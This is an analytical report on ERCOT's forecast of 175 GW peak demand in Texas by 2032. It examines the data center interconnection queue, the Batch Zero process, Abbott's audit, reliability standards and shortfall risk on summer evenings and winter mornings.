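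Peak demand would have to grow about 11.5% a year to rise from 91.3 GW to 175 GW in the six years to 2032. Between the records set in 2023 and 2026, it grew 2.2% a year. At that pace, the peak would be about 104 GW in 2032, close to the 104.5 GW for ordinary demand alone.

Average demand grew at nearly the same rate as the peak records, which a single hot afternoon can distort. The busiest week of 2026 averaged 6% more than the busiest week of 2023, according to federal figures published by the American Public Power Association (2026), or about 2.1% a year. Data centers that run day and night would raise this average as well as the peak. Monthly comparisons are less useful because growth varies widely from month to month. Generation was 9.3% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, but only 1.6% higher in May.

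Past growth is a poor guide to an industry that only recently became large. Large loads drew 5.9 GW in April and would have to draw about eleven times as much to reach 65 GW, which means growing roughly 50% a year for six years. That is possible from a small base, but it would eventually require connecting more than 20 GW of new demand in a single year. By comparison, Texas's total peak demand rose by less than 6 GW in the three years to 2026.

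### How earlier forecasts have done

Only the first two years of ERCOT's 2025 forecast can be compared with actual demand. The 2023 peak demand record of 85.5 GW stood until July 2026, so the 2025 peak must have been lower.

| | 2025 (GW) | 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual peak | below 85.5 | 91.3 |
| ERCOT's adjusted forecast, April 2025 | 85.8 | 94.7 |
| Utilities' figures at face value, April 2025 | 94 | 109 |
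| Preliminary forecast, April 2026 | – | 112.4 |

The adjusted forecast for 2026 was 3.7% too high, in a summer with a severe heat wave. The utilities' figures were 19% too high a year ahead, and their next set was 23% too high only three months ahead. These errors support ERCOT's decision to discount the utilities' figures. The 2026 results are much weaker evidence about 2032, because the adjusted forecast put most of the growth in later years. The summer of 2027 will be a much harder test, because demand would have to rise by 13 GW in one year to reach the forecast 104.3 GW.

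ERCOT's 2024 forecasts were for years too far ahead to check in this way. That year's transmission plan used a range of 130 to 148 GW for 2030. In the accompanying report, ERCOT (2024) listed five major sources of uncertainty: large industrial loads, the weather, the economy, energy efficiency and customers' response to prices. The 2025 report left large loads out of its equivalent list but explained elsewhere how ERCOT had discounted them.

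ERCOT's adjusted view of 2030 has barely changed since 2025. That year it forecast 139 GW for 2030, and steady growth toward 175 GW in 2032 would put 2030 demand at about 141 GW. The unadjusted forecast for 2030 rose from 208 to 320 GW over the past year. Vegas's number is therefore more consistent with ERCOT's earlier work than the jump to 368 GW and back might suggest. It could still be wrong, though, and each year of slow growth means demand would have to grow faster in the remaining years to reach it.

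Ascend's independent forecast of 120 GW in 2030 requires growth of 7.1% a year, more than three times the recent rate. The forecast is close to the 119 GW that ERCOT's old contracts-only method gave for 2031, although Ascend bases its figure on the supply of power plants. According to Wilden, the company expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection to have no matching generation in 2030.

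### The replacement forecast is late

ERCOT was due to have an adjusted forecast in mid-August, once it had sorted the Batch Zero projects into categories, but Abbott's order of 3 August stopped that. In slides for the PUC's meeting on 20 August, ERCOT (2026) recommended waiting until it had settled which projects were Base Load, because a forecast using verified projects would be more accurate. It issued provisional classifications on 3 September, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Developers could dispute the classifications, and ERCOT still had to verify the projects.

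ERCOT plans to file its verification report on 10 December, a week before the PUC meets to consider it. The forecast will follow, and until it does, 175 GW remains a figure from spoken testimony. The delay also holds up ERCOT's assessment of whether the grid will meet the state's reliability standard, and it could postpone the December report on supply and demand.

DiGangi wrote in September that ERCOT's long-term forecast reaches 154 GW by 2035. That appears to be the 2025 adjusted forecast rather than a replacement, since the last peak on Lamb and Morris's chart is 154,077 MW.

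The Base Load total could still change. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail verification or do not respond, which would lower the total. The total would rise if ERCOT classified any of the 25 GW of undecided projects as Base Load.

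## How many of the proposed data centers will connect

The 65 GW of Base Load behind the 2032 forecast is a small part of what companies have asked for. Data centers made up roughly 90% of the 474 GW in the queue in June 2026, according to Vegas. Batch Zero was partly meant to identify serious projects, but ERCOT had not finished sorting them when Governor Abbott ordered an audit in August. Until the audit's results are out, the best evidence of how many data centers will connect is the record of earlier projects and the supply of equipment.

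### Why the queue is so long

ERCOT's large-load queue held 38 GW in September 2022, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's published slides. It grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. ERCOT received 198 more requests in the first three months of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, bringing the queue to about 410 GW (Billo, 2026, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*). They included a group of 137 requests for about 140 GW by 2036, an average of about 1 GW each, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026).

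The old rules rewarded companies for applying early. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that utilities studied each project separately, and that other data centers were joining so fast that a study was out of date almost as soon as it was finished. A developer who waited until a project was ready risked losing the spare capacity nearby to others. Developers therefore had reason to apply before buying equipment or signing a tenant, and each early request made the studies of nearby projects less reliable.

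Some requests are duplicates. A company that wants one data center can ask for power at several sites and build wherever it gets power soonest, but every request counts toward the queue. Many requests appear to be such "phantom" loads from hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, according to Energy Central's summary of the Latitude Media article. ERCOT now makes developers disclose substantially similar requests, which should help it find duplicates.

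Other projects have no customer or financing. Their developers still benefit from a place in the queue, because a tenant or lender will want to know that power is available. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that regulators and people in the industry suspect much of the demand is speculative. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that when the queue reached that size in May, senior ERCOT officials cautioned that the total meant far less than it seemed to.

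Most of the queue was at a very early stage in April. Of the 446 GW ERCOT was tracking, 321 GW was in its "no studies submitted" category, which also includes power that ERCOT had reviewed and declined. Another 94 GW was under review, and 22 GW had met ERCOT's further requirements. Only 9 GW had permission to start.

### How Batch Zero works

ERCOT can divide the available transmission capacity among many projects by studying them together. It was the first US grid operator to adopt such a process for large customers, according to its June news release. The PUC approved the rules on 18 June 2026, after more than 80 meetings with developers, utilities and others.

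To enter, most projects needed an earlier study of how they would affect the grid. The deadline was 10 July, and ERCOT allowed no extensions. Developers later sent it 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules. ERCOT decided not to pursue the 21 that concerned missing studies.

In April, projects with any study at ERCOT, including those already approved, totaled about 125 GW. By late July, projects with a qualifying study totaled 224 GW. The two counts may define a study differently, but the increase suggests that many developers completed studies to meet the deadline. A study is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a company will build.

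By 20 August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the required computer models, known as dynamic models, and found only about 18% acceptable on the first attempt. Developers had 24 days to correct the rest, and ERCOT removes projects that fail to.

Most projects had to post security of $50,000 per MW by 24 July, according to *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*, a note by the law firm Butler Snow. Jessie Horn, a senior counsel at the PUC, told regulators that the payment encourages developers to request only what they need, Inside Climate News reported. The $50 million due for a 1 GW project would stop a speculator with no backers, but it is small for a company planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on an AI data center of that size. Such a company might well pay it to keep a second site in reserve.

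ERCOT then sorts the eligible projects into two groups, Base Load and studied load. Base Load effectively keeps the capacity assigned to it in earlier work. It also includes projects from approved transmission plans, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Studied load, which ERCOT's slides also call allocated load, must share the remaining capacity.

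Projects can qualify as Base Load in several ways. Some are already running. Others passed an earlier stability assessment or were part of a 2024 plan for the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas. Developers of projects at a later stage of preparation may have to swear that they have ordered equipment with a delivery time of at least 18 months, signed a contract with a builder and confirmed a customer. The strength of the evidence behind Base Load projects can therefore vary widely.

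ERCOT starts the study with models of the network in each summer from 2028 to 2032, removes transmission lines that have not completed its review, and adds recently approved ones. It then tests the network at the summer peak, with no solar power, and at the fall peak, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026). A developer who asked for 1,000 MW might get 200 MW in 2028 and the full amount in 2032. The results also show developers what they must pay for connections and network upgrades.

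ERCOT is due to deliver these results by 9 April 2027 and a transmission plan that fall. Developers who missed Batch Zero can apply for the next study, Batch 1, in the summer of 2027. Under the rules, a customer can also connect by agreeing to let ERCOT cut its power use when local lines are full, or by building its own power plant.

Much of the process depends on sworn statements, and ERCOT originally planned to check only a sample of them during the study. It can also ask for documents such as building contracts and bank statements, which a developer with no real project would find hard to produce.

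### The July sorting

Vegas gave senators a preliminary count of the projects as of 28 July. The last column is the requested power divided by the number of projects.

| Status | Projects | Power requested (GW) | Average request (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as Base Load | 150 | 65 | 430 |
| Eligible, but group undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 |
| Excluded for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 430 |
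| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 |
| Total | 688 | 498 | 720 |

The total is 24 GW higher than the 474 GW elsewhere in Vegas's slides, which include no explanation for the difference. The most likely reason is that the lower figure dates from June. The queue had grown by 36 GW since late May, so another month of requests could easily account for 24 GW.

Press reports put more than 1,800 projects in the queue, but ERCOT sorted only 688. The higher number may include smaller loads or requests that developers have since withdrawn.

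ERCOT excluded 294 GW, or 59% of the total. Those projects can still apply to Batch 1, but they will start at least a year behind and may need transmission lines that nobody has planned yet. Few of them are likely to be running at full size by 2032. Developers of projects without a study also requested about twice as much power per project as developers of those in Base Load. Data centers have become larger, so newer requests would be larger anyway, but developers who have spent little on a project also have less reason to keep their requests modest.

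Enverus, an energy data company, had expected far fewer projects to qualify. After assessing 197 projects against 12 signs of readiness, it estimated in June that Batch Zero would include 55 projects, totaling 21.7 GW, and that another 62, totaling 37 GW, would probably have to wait (Haubert, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). ERCOT found 326 eligible, so Enverus's list must have missed many of them. Its estimate may still indicate how many projects looked well advanced to an outsider.

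### Abbott's pause and the audit

ERCOT halted the Batch Zero study on 3 August, the day of Abbott's order. It also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. ERCOT counted 17 projects due to start by the end of 2026 that lacked only this approval. Together they would draw up to 6.6 GW within five years.

The pause does not apply to large loads other than data centers and crypto mines, such as factories. Medium loads, between 25 and 75 MW, can also keep connecting because Batch Zero does not cover them. In April, ERCOT listed 157 medium data centers and crypto mines, totaling about 8.8 GW of demand. That is more than the 17 projects on hold, although some of the medium projects may be years from starting.

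ERCOT also tried to keep the pause from delaying projects due in 2027. A large load must be included in a quarterly assessment of the grid's stability before it can start, and the Batch Zero rules allowed only projects with a final classification to be included. ERCOT told market participants that on 20 August the PUC let it include projects with a provisional classification. Six projects totaling 2.0 GW were expected in the August assessment, and another 17 totaling 6.9 GW could qualify for the November one. Without the change, these projects would have missed their dates even if they later passed the audit.

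The audit has two parts. The first checks whether Batch Zero projects meet the entry rules, and covers about 250 to 300 projects with 200 GW of demand (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). ERCOT had already planned spot checks on these projects, but Seely told the PUC that it was "moving that verification process now to the front of the line". ERCOT can also inspect certain Base Load sites that are due to start before April 2027.

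The other part is the survey of water use, ownership and effects on neighbors that Abbott wanted. It also covers medium loads, and ERCOT expected to question more than 400 data centers and other users, according to *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (Weber, 2026). The 157 medium loads and the 250 to 300 Batch Zero projects add up to roughly that number. Inside Climate News reported about 500. Seely said ERCOT was working with a consultant on ways to verify some of the answers. ERCOT plans to identify companies that don't respond, but only in a confidential version of its report.

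Even before developers had answered the questions, ERCOT provisionally found that some projects they had entered as already running did not meet the test for that group, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification* notice (2026). ERCOT planned to ask the PUC to let these projects qualify another way, with 14 business days to submit the evidence. Any that fail to do so will have to wait for a later study.

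Three days after Abbott's order, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported an estimate by the energy research company BloombergNEF that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion, or up to about $300 million per GW. The 49.8 GW is more than seven times the load of the 17 projects that were otherwise ready, so most of it must belong to projects at earlier stages. Those projects would lose time mainly if the Batch Zero results came late. In August ERCOT had not asked to move the April 2027 deadline, because it did not yet know how the audit would affect that date.

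A delay of a few months would matter much less in 2032 than it does now, though it could matter more if lenders or tenants gave up on projects in the meantime. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised developers and power suppliers to treat the audit as a condition for financing, customer commitments and construction schedules, as well as for the grid connection.

ERCOT had not published the audit as of 7 December 2026, when Focal News' *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that it was expected that week. On 1 December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page contained questionnaires and instructions but no findings, so there is no official figure yet for how many projects passed.

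### The record of earlier projects

About 0.9% of the power requested is in use, according to lli-radar, but most of the projects in the queue are not due to start yet. A fairer test is to compare the power in use with the amount developers said they would need by now.

In June 2025 the queue included 18.2 GW due by the end of that year and 37.2 GW due by the end of 2026, according to a chart of ERCOT data in White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025). By February 2026 only 5.7 GW was operating, ERCOT engineer Patrick Gravois told a conference held by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid (NERC, 2026, *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference*). That is 31% of the power due by the end of 2025, or 48% if we include another 3.1 GW that had permission to start but was not operating.

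The projects due in 2026 are also likely to fall well short of their combined 37.2 GW. In April, 9.1 GW was running or had permission to start. Adding the full 6.6 GW of the 17 projects on hold would bring the total to 15.7 GW, or 42% of the amount due. ERCOT may have approved other projects between April and August, but it would have needed to approve another 21.5 GW to reach 37.2 GW.

These shares are lower than the 55.4% success rate in ERCOT's 2025 forecast, but that rate measured how many projects had started rather than how much power they used, and it excluded requests that no utility had vouched for. None of these figures is a completion rate for 2032, because a data center that missed its 2025 date could still open in 2027.

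Even the figure for operating load overstates how much power these customers use at once. ERCOT calculates it by adding up the highest demand ever recorded at each site, although the sites peaked at different times. Its March 2026 update put their highest combined demand in a month at 3.8 GW, or 42% of the 9.0 GW with permission to start. (The slide dates the reading to March 2025, probably a misprint.) Crypto mines that had switched off and data centers still filling with servers probably explain much of the gap. A newly approved data center may therefore take years to use its full allowance.

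Developers' plans for the next few quarters are more ambitious. In June, Billo told ERCOT's board that the latest stability assessment included 3.9 GW of large loads due to start in the last quarter of 2026. With the 2.0 GW and 6.9 GW due in the first two quarters of 2027, that makes 12.7 GW in nine months, or about 17 GW a year. Reaching 65 GW by 2032 would take about 59 GW of new load, or roughly 10 GW a year. At the planned pace, demand would reach that level even if many projects were delayed or cancelled.

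If projects deliver 31% to 48% of that 17 GW on time, as in the comparison for 2025, a rough estimate is that Texas would gain 5 to 8 GW a year, or 32 to 49 GW over six years. Late projects would raise the total, and projects that had to post security may do better than those in the old queue. But many of the projects in the 12.7 GW will not reach full power in their first year, so demand would rise more slowly than planned. On this evidence, large loads could grow to several times their present size and still fall short of 65 GW.

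Utilities are more optimistic. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expected about 14 GW of its projects to qualify for Batch Zero and its total load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions that comply with SB 6, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. A contract is better evidence that a project will connect than a place in the queue, but a customer with a contract can still arrive late or use less power than it reserved. Utilities also earn money by building lines for new customers, which gives them a reason to be optimistic.

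### Limits on equipment and power plants

A developer who has not yet ordered transformers and other heavy electrical equipment will have trouble opening a data center soon. If delivery takes 18 months, equipment ordered in December 2026 would arrive in June 2028 and would still have to be installed. That would delay many projects planned for 2027 and 2028, but it leaves enough time before 2032. The wait for data center equipment is therefore a weaker reason to doubt the 2032 forecast than the supply of power plants.

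Ascend Analytics considers power plants the main limit. Wilden reported its finding that more than 80% of new large loads will lack matching generation by 2030. Ascend's estimate of 40 GW of new generation gives a similar result, since it would cover only 19% of the 212 GW of new load that utilities reported for 2030. But the 212 GW came from the forecast that regulators rejected as too high. The same 40 GW would cover about 60% of the 65 GW of Base Load.

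The 40 GW figure may also be too low. Texas added 16 GW of generation in the year before the Senate hearing, and at that rate it would add 40 GW in two and a half years. Ascend might expect construction to slow, or it might count solar farms and batteries at less than full capacity because they cannot run all day. Counting them that way would make sense for data centers, which need power day and night.

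It is also unclear whether a lack of power plants would keep data centers from connecting, as Ascend assumes. ERCOT designed Batch Zero to allocate transmission capacity, according to its *PUCT Report* (2026), and a project could get enough of that capacity before companies have built enough plants to supply the project. Developers might then wait or bring their own generators. If they connected anyway, demand could grow faster than Ascend expects and leave the grid with less spare power when supply is tightest.

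## The hours in which supply could fall short

New data centers would raise demand at every hour, but the grid has much less spare capacity at some hours than at others. Demand reached its record peak at around 5 p.m. on 22 July 2026, when the grid had more than 20,000 MW to spare and solar farms supplied almost a third of the power. By around 9 p.m. the sun had set, but demand was still high.

### Why the peak is not the riskiest hour

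Planners watch net load, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar farms. Gas, coal and nuclear plants and batteries have to meet it. In a guide to its planning reports, ERCOT (2025) calls peak net load a better indicator of risk than peak demand. In summer, net load usually peaks in the early evening, when solar output drops but homes are still hot. In winter, it tends to peak in the morning, before solar output picks up.

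Cobler reported that solar output reached a record 34,700 MW on 27 July and that batteries discharged at a record 11,980 MW on 22 July. Batteries can store some of the afternoon's solar power for the evening, but they have to cover a large drop in solar output. *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026) reports that ERCOT's forecast for summer 2026 put demand at 9 p.m. only about 13 GW below the 5 p.m. peak.

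If demand fell by that much on 22 July, it was still about 79 GW at 9 p.m. At the record 5 p.m. peak, solar had supplied about 29 GW and other sources 62 GW. With no solar at 9 p.m., those other sources would have had to produce about 17 GW more than at the peak. Batteries discharging at that day's record rate could have covered 12 GW of the increase. A change in wind output could have raised or lowered the remaining 5 GW or so.

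In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) estimated that the chance of an energy emergency in July would be highest between 8 and 9 p.m., at less than 1%. The Sierra Club chapter gave the figures as 0.21% for an emergency and 0.11% for rolling outages.

On the evening of 6 September 2023, ERCOT declared a level 2 emergency, one step short of ordering outages. Demand was close to that summer's highest, but the sun set earlier than in July, and more gas and coal plants than usual were down for maintenance. Wind output, which had been above 15 GW for most of the week, fell to 5 or 6 GW. This account comes from *Forecasting the Future of the ERCOT Grid, Part 1* (Reed and Bennett, 2026), a report for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that favors gas. Companies have added many batteries since 2023, so a similar evening would now be easier to get through.

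### Demand that does not fall at night

Data centers run day and night, so they add almost as much demand at 9 p.m. as at 5 p.m. ERCOT's December 2025 forecasts, which Warnken and Olson presented, show the effect. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Summer | Demand at the 5 p.m. peak (GW) | Demand at 9 p.m., when net load peaks (GW) | Difference (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 94.2 | 81.4 | 12.7 |
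| 2027 | 103.7 | 91.1 | 12.6 |
| 2028 | 120.9 | 108.3 | 12.6 |
| 2029 | 127.9 | 115.5 | 12.4 |
| 2030 | 138.0 | 126.2 | 11.8 |

Demand at 9 p.m. rises by about 45 GW in four years, slightly more than the afternoon peak does. New solar farms can help meet the afternoon increase, but they can help in the evening only by charging batteries earlier in the day.

On a cold winter day, household demand usually peaks in the morning and again in the evening, with a dip overnight. For February 2025, ERCOT (2025) estimated that the risk of an emergency was highest between 7 and 8 a.m., at 2.14%, but it also found some risk throughout the night. It attributed the overnight risk to data centers and other large loads that run constantly and flatten the usual winter pattern. Operators use the overnight dip to recharge batteries, so higher overnight demand leaves less power for recharging.

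### Why cold spells are harder for batteries

Reed and Bennett estimate that the tight period on a summer evening lasts two or three hours. Demand then falls, and batteries can recharge before the next afternoon. During a winter storm, demand stays high all night and peaks around sunrise. Clouds may keep solar output low the next day, and wind can stay weak for days.

Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, was a mild example of this pattern. For about 24 hours wind farms averaged 7 GW, or 17% of their capacity, and on 25 January solar output never rose above 37% of capacity. Battery owners saved their charge for the morning of 26 January, when demand peaked, and they had enough. But that peak was 75.6 GW, about 5 GW below the winter record. The storm fell partly on a weekend, and many people stayed at home because of icy roads.

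Reed and Bennett then simulated a one-in-ten-year storm in 2030. They raised peak demand to about 110 GW, cut wind output by 40% and solar by 50% from their normal case, and took about 10 GW of gas and coal plants out of service. The simulated outages lasted nearly 72 hours and peaked at 23 GW. Customers went without 595 GWh, about 8% of what they would have used. A web version of their paper gives the duration as over 40 hours, so that figure is less certain than the other results.

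The model also discharged the batteries very early in the storm, which owners did not do during Fern. Better timing would have reduced the shortage in the worst hours, but it could not have prevented most of the total. If the model's 38.5 GW of batteries could run at full power for 2.4 hours, the average for projects now seeking connection, they would hold about 92 GWh when fully charged, less than a sixth of the missing energy.

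In the simulated heat wave, demand peaked higher, at 125 GW, but customers lost only 231 GWh, in outages of a few hours each over four or five days. Crowded transmission lines caused some of these outages, even though the grid as a whole had enough capacity.

### Winter Storm Uri and what has changed since

Texas appeared to have enough capacity for the winter of 2021. ERCOT had forecast a peak of 67.2 GW, and Reed and Bennett count 79.0 GW of capacity that it could have expected to rely on. When Winter Storm Uri arrived in February, more than 30 GW of gas and coal plants failed while demand rose above the forecast. At the worst point, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off about 20 GW of demand, and the outages lasted about three days.

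Gas plants failed because equipment froze, and many could not get fuel because wells had frozen or pipelines had lost pressure. Goggin (2026) told Congress that national gas production fell by around 20%. Some gas facilities also lost electricity in the outages, which reduced the fuel supply further. Planners usually assume that a few plants will break down independently, so an ordinary reserve gives little protection when one cause disables many plants at once.

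ERCOT's inspectors began their fifth winter of plant checks in late 2025 under the weather rules that followed Winter Storm Uri (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT put the chance of an emergency that December below 1%, down from a high of 4.9% the previous winter, though the grid had also gained more than 11 GW of generating capacity.

About 10 GW of gas and coal plants were out of service during Fern, less than a third of the capacity that failed in Uri. ERCOT declared only a local transmission emergency and avoided rotating outages. This is good evidence that the plants are better prepared, but Fern was a weaker test than Uri. It brought mostly sleet, which did little damage to power lines and wind turbines, and demand was lower than it could have been.

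Fuel supply remains a risk, because frozen wells still cut national gas production by 10 billion cubic feet a day during Winter Storm Fern, half the drop during Uri. Robb (2026), testifying for NERC about the wider North American grid, called Fern a near miss. ERCOT has also adopted more cautious assumptions in its models about how well the new weather protection works.

### How planners measure the risk

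The traditional measure is the reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds expected peak demand. A grid with 110 GW available and a 100 GW peak has a margin of 10%. Planners count only the capacity they can expect from each source in the risky hours. For batteries, wind and solar they often use "effective load carrying capability", which is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would improve the grid's reliability as much as the source does.

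Reed and Bennett's estimates for the winter of 2030 show how much this matters. The final column is expected output divided by installed capacity.

| Source | Installed (GW) | Expected when supply is tight (GW) | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 76.8 | 67.5 | 88% |
| Coal | 12.6 | 11.7 | 93% |
| Nuclear | 5.3 | 5.2 | 98% |
| Wind | 50.2 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Solar | 69.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Batteries | 43.3 | 11.9 | 27% |
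| Other | 2.5 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Total | 260.6 | 103.8 | 40% |

The margin is −1.1% with the paper's own forecast of 105 GW for peak demand that winter, and would be −13.5% with ERCOT's forecast of 120 GW. Batteries count for only 27% of their capacity because they cannot run through a long night, even if nearly all of them work.

A reserve margin gives no indication of how long a shortage would last or how many customers would lose power. The PUC therefore adopted a standard with three tests, which ERCOT applies by simulating the grid under many combinations of weather and equipment failures. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* defines them as follows:

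- **Frequency:** ordered outages must occur no more than once in ten years on average.
- **Duration:** an outage must last less than 12 hours. No more than 1% of simulations may exceed this limit.
- **Size:** the amount of demand cut off must be small enough for utilities to rotate the outages safely. Again, no more than 1% of simulations may exceed the limit.

For 2026, ERCOT (2026) proposed limiting the size of outages to 13,988 MW, based on information from the companies that operate the lines. The outages during Winter Storm Uri were well above that limit and lasted about six times as long as the standard allows.

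ERCOT must test the grid at least once every three years, both as it is and as ERCOT expects it to be three years later. If the grid fails, ERCOT has to propose changes to the market and estimate their cost. The independent market monitor reviews the proposals, and the PUC decides whether to act. A failing result would strengthen the case for new payments to power plants, but the PUC would not have to adopt any particular kind.

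### What the latest assessments found

ERCOT's most recent report on capacity, demand and reserves dates from December 2025. In its main scenario, the margin is 18.3% at the hour of peak demand in summer 2026, as the Sierra Club chapter noted. The summer and winter margins then shrink each year and fall below zero in 2028.

A negative margin in 2028 is a warning, not a prediction of outages. Of the planned plants, the report counts only those that have signed a connection agreement, paid for their connection and met other conditions, so it leaves out plants that companies have yet to commit to. It also includes 32 GW of new large loads in demand by the summer of 2028, and the margin will be higher if many of those are late. The report also has scenarios in which data centers reduce their power use or the state's loan program brings in more gas plants.

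ERCOT skipped the May 2026 edition because it was still correcting its demand forecast. A late edition would have had limited value so close to the December one, according to ERCOT's *Generation Capacity Information in Lieu of May 2026 Report* (2026). The PUC's staff agreed that a late report would duplicate work. ERCOT published its generating capacity figures anyway, but reserve margins cannot be calculated from them without a demand forecast. The next edition is due in December 2026, unless the audit delays it.

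The PUC's standard required ERCOT to begin its first formal assessment in 2026, covering that year and 2029. ERCOT has not published final results because this work also depends on the new forecast. In a trial run, the 2026 grid did worse than the easy summer might suggest. It would have needed another 15 GW of "perfect capacity" (imaginary plants that never fail) to pass all three tests, according to ERCOT's *February 2025 Update to WMS* (2026).

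The trial and the summer are consistent because a grid can handle most summers comfortably and still fail in a rare winter. The simulations include the severe cold of 1983 and 1989. Giving more weight to recent weather lowers the expected number of outages because those two years count for less, but 2021 and other recent high-risk years then count for more, which offsets part of the reduction. The weighting could therefore affect how much new capacity Texas appears to need.

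Hanson and colleagues reported that ERCOT used the trial to derive provisional target margins of 22% for summer and 20% for winter. The previous target was 13.75%. The 18.3% margin for the summer of 2026 exceeds the old target but would fall short of the new summer target.

NERC agrees with ERCOT about which hours are risky. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* from Texas RE, which oversees reliability in the region for NERC, summarizes the findings. The risk is concentrated around 9 p.m. in summer and on winter mornings and evenings, and there is no shortage on summer afternoons. Warnken and Olson noted that the near-term outlook had improved since the 2024 assessment. But by 2029, the risky periods grow longer in summer and winter and also appear in spring and autumn, when many plants shut down for maintenance.

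NERC identified New England and the Northwest, not Texas, as the US regions at elevated risk in summer 2026, according to Brooks (2026) in *Review of NERC’s 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*. The long-term outlook is more disputed. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that NERC's margins are much tighter than the real ones are likely to be, partly because of how it counts future generation. They wrote the review for environmental groups, including the Sierra Club. But NERC itself acknowledged that newer forecasts for ERCOT showed slower growth over the next few years because some data centers were delayed or cancelled.

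### A summer night and a winter dawn in 2032

A simple calculation can show what the 175 GW forecast would mean for the riskiest hours. It compares 9 p.m. on a hot, still summer night with 7 to 8 a.m. during a winter storm, using these assumptions:

- **Demand** is 12 GW below the summer peak in both hours. That is close to ERCOT's forecast difference between 5 p.m. and 9 p.m. in 2030, and between its summer and winter peaks that year. If the summer peak is 175 GW, demand in both hours is 163 GW.
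- **Gas, coal, nuclear and other plants** supply 86 GW. This is Reed and Bennett's estimate for 2030, after allowing for about 11 GW of outages. It includes about 8.4 GW of new gas capacity, close to the 8.8 GW that ERCOT (2026) expects by the end of 2029, and assumes that companies add no more by 2032.
- **Wind** supplies 7.5 GW, or 15% of capacity, about the same share as on the evening of the 2023 emergency.
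- **Solar** supplies nothing.
- **Batteries** start full, with 43 GW of power and 104 GWh of energy. Their power is Reed and Bennett's figure for 2030, and they can run for 2.4 hours at full output.

The table assumes that data centers do not reduce their use and that ERCOT keeps no capacity in reserve. Without batteries, supply is 93.5 GW in both hours. The table compares this supply with four levels of summer peak demand: ordinary demand alone, Ascend's forecast for 2030, Base Load at half of its requested power, and Vegas's figure.

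| Summer peak (GW) | Demand in the risky hour (GW) | Gap for batteries to fill (GW) | How long a full charge lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 99 | 5.5 | 19 hours |
| 120 | 108 | 14.5 | 7 hours |
| 144 | 132 | 38.5 | 2.7 hours |
| 175 | 163 | 69.5 | Batteries are 26 GW short immediately |

If demand reached 175 GW, batteries could not fill the gap even for a moment. Supply would also be about 30 GW short at 5 p.m., before counting batteries, if 70 GW of solar farms performed as well as solar did at the peak on 22 July. This suggests that Texas would need far more supply than in this example to connect all of this demand and run it around the clock.

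At lower levels of demand, the length of the shortage matters more. If the tight period on a summer evening lasts three hours, batteries can supply an average of 35 GW, enough for the grid to meet a summer peak of about 140 GW. Constant data center demand could lengthen that period. If it lasts five hours, the grid can meet a peak of only about 126 GW.

In January, solar farms produce little for about 14 hours. If demand stays near its dawn level all night, the same batteries can supply an average of only 7.4 GW. With that contribution, the grid could meet demand of 101 GW at dawn, equivalent to a summer peak of about 113 GW. The real limit would be somewhat higher because demand usually dips overnight, but only on the first night. If solar output peaked at 37% of capacity the next day, as it did during Winter Storm Fern, no more than 18 GW would be available to recharge the batteries. They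 would need almost six hours at that rate to recharge fully, so many would start the second night partly empty.

In the summer case, demand has by far the largest effect, varying by 64 GW between the first and last rows of the table. Wind at 40% of capacity would add 12.5 GW, and two more years of battery construction at the same pace would add about 13 GW. Outages at gas, coal and nuclear plants ranged from 8.5 to 19.7 GW in the summer of 2025, according to Texas RE, so a bad day for those plants would remove another 8.5 GW of supply from the example. Even with strong wind, the extra batteries and the fewest outages, supply would barely cover demand at 9 p.m. if the summer peak were 175 GW, and the batteries would run out within about two and a half hours.

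Demand matters just as much in winter, but plant failures could also determine whether supply falls short. If 30 GW of plants failed, as in Winter Storm Uri, instead of 11 GW, supply without batteries would fall to about 75 GW. Even with no new data centers, demand of 99 GW would then drain the batteries in a little over four hours, long before dawn.

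## Gas plants, batteries and other ways to add supply

On 30 June 2026, companies had 462,785 MW of new supply waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid, about five times the record peak demand. Solar farms and batteries made up 72% of it. If companies built all of it, Texas would have plenty of power on summer afternoons but much less to spare on winter nights. But developers will abandon most of these projects, and they complete some kinds more often than others.

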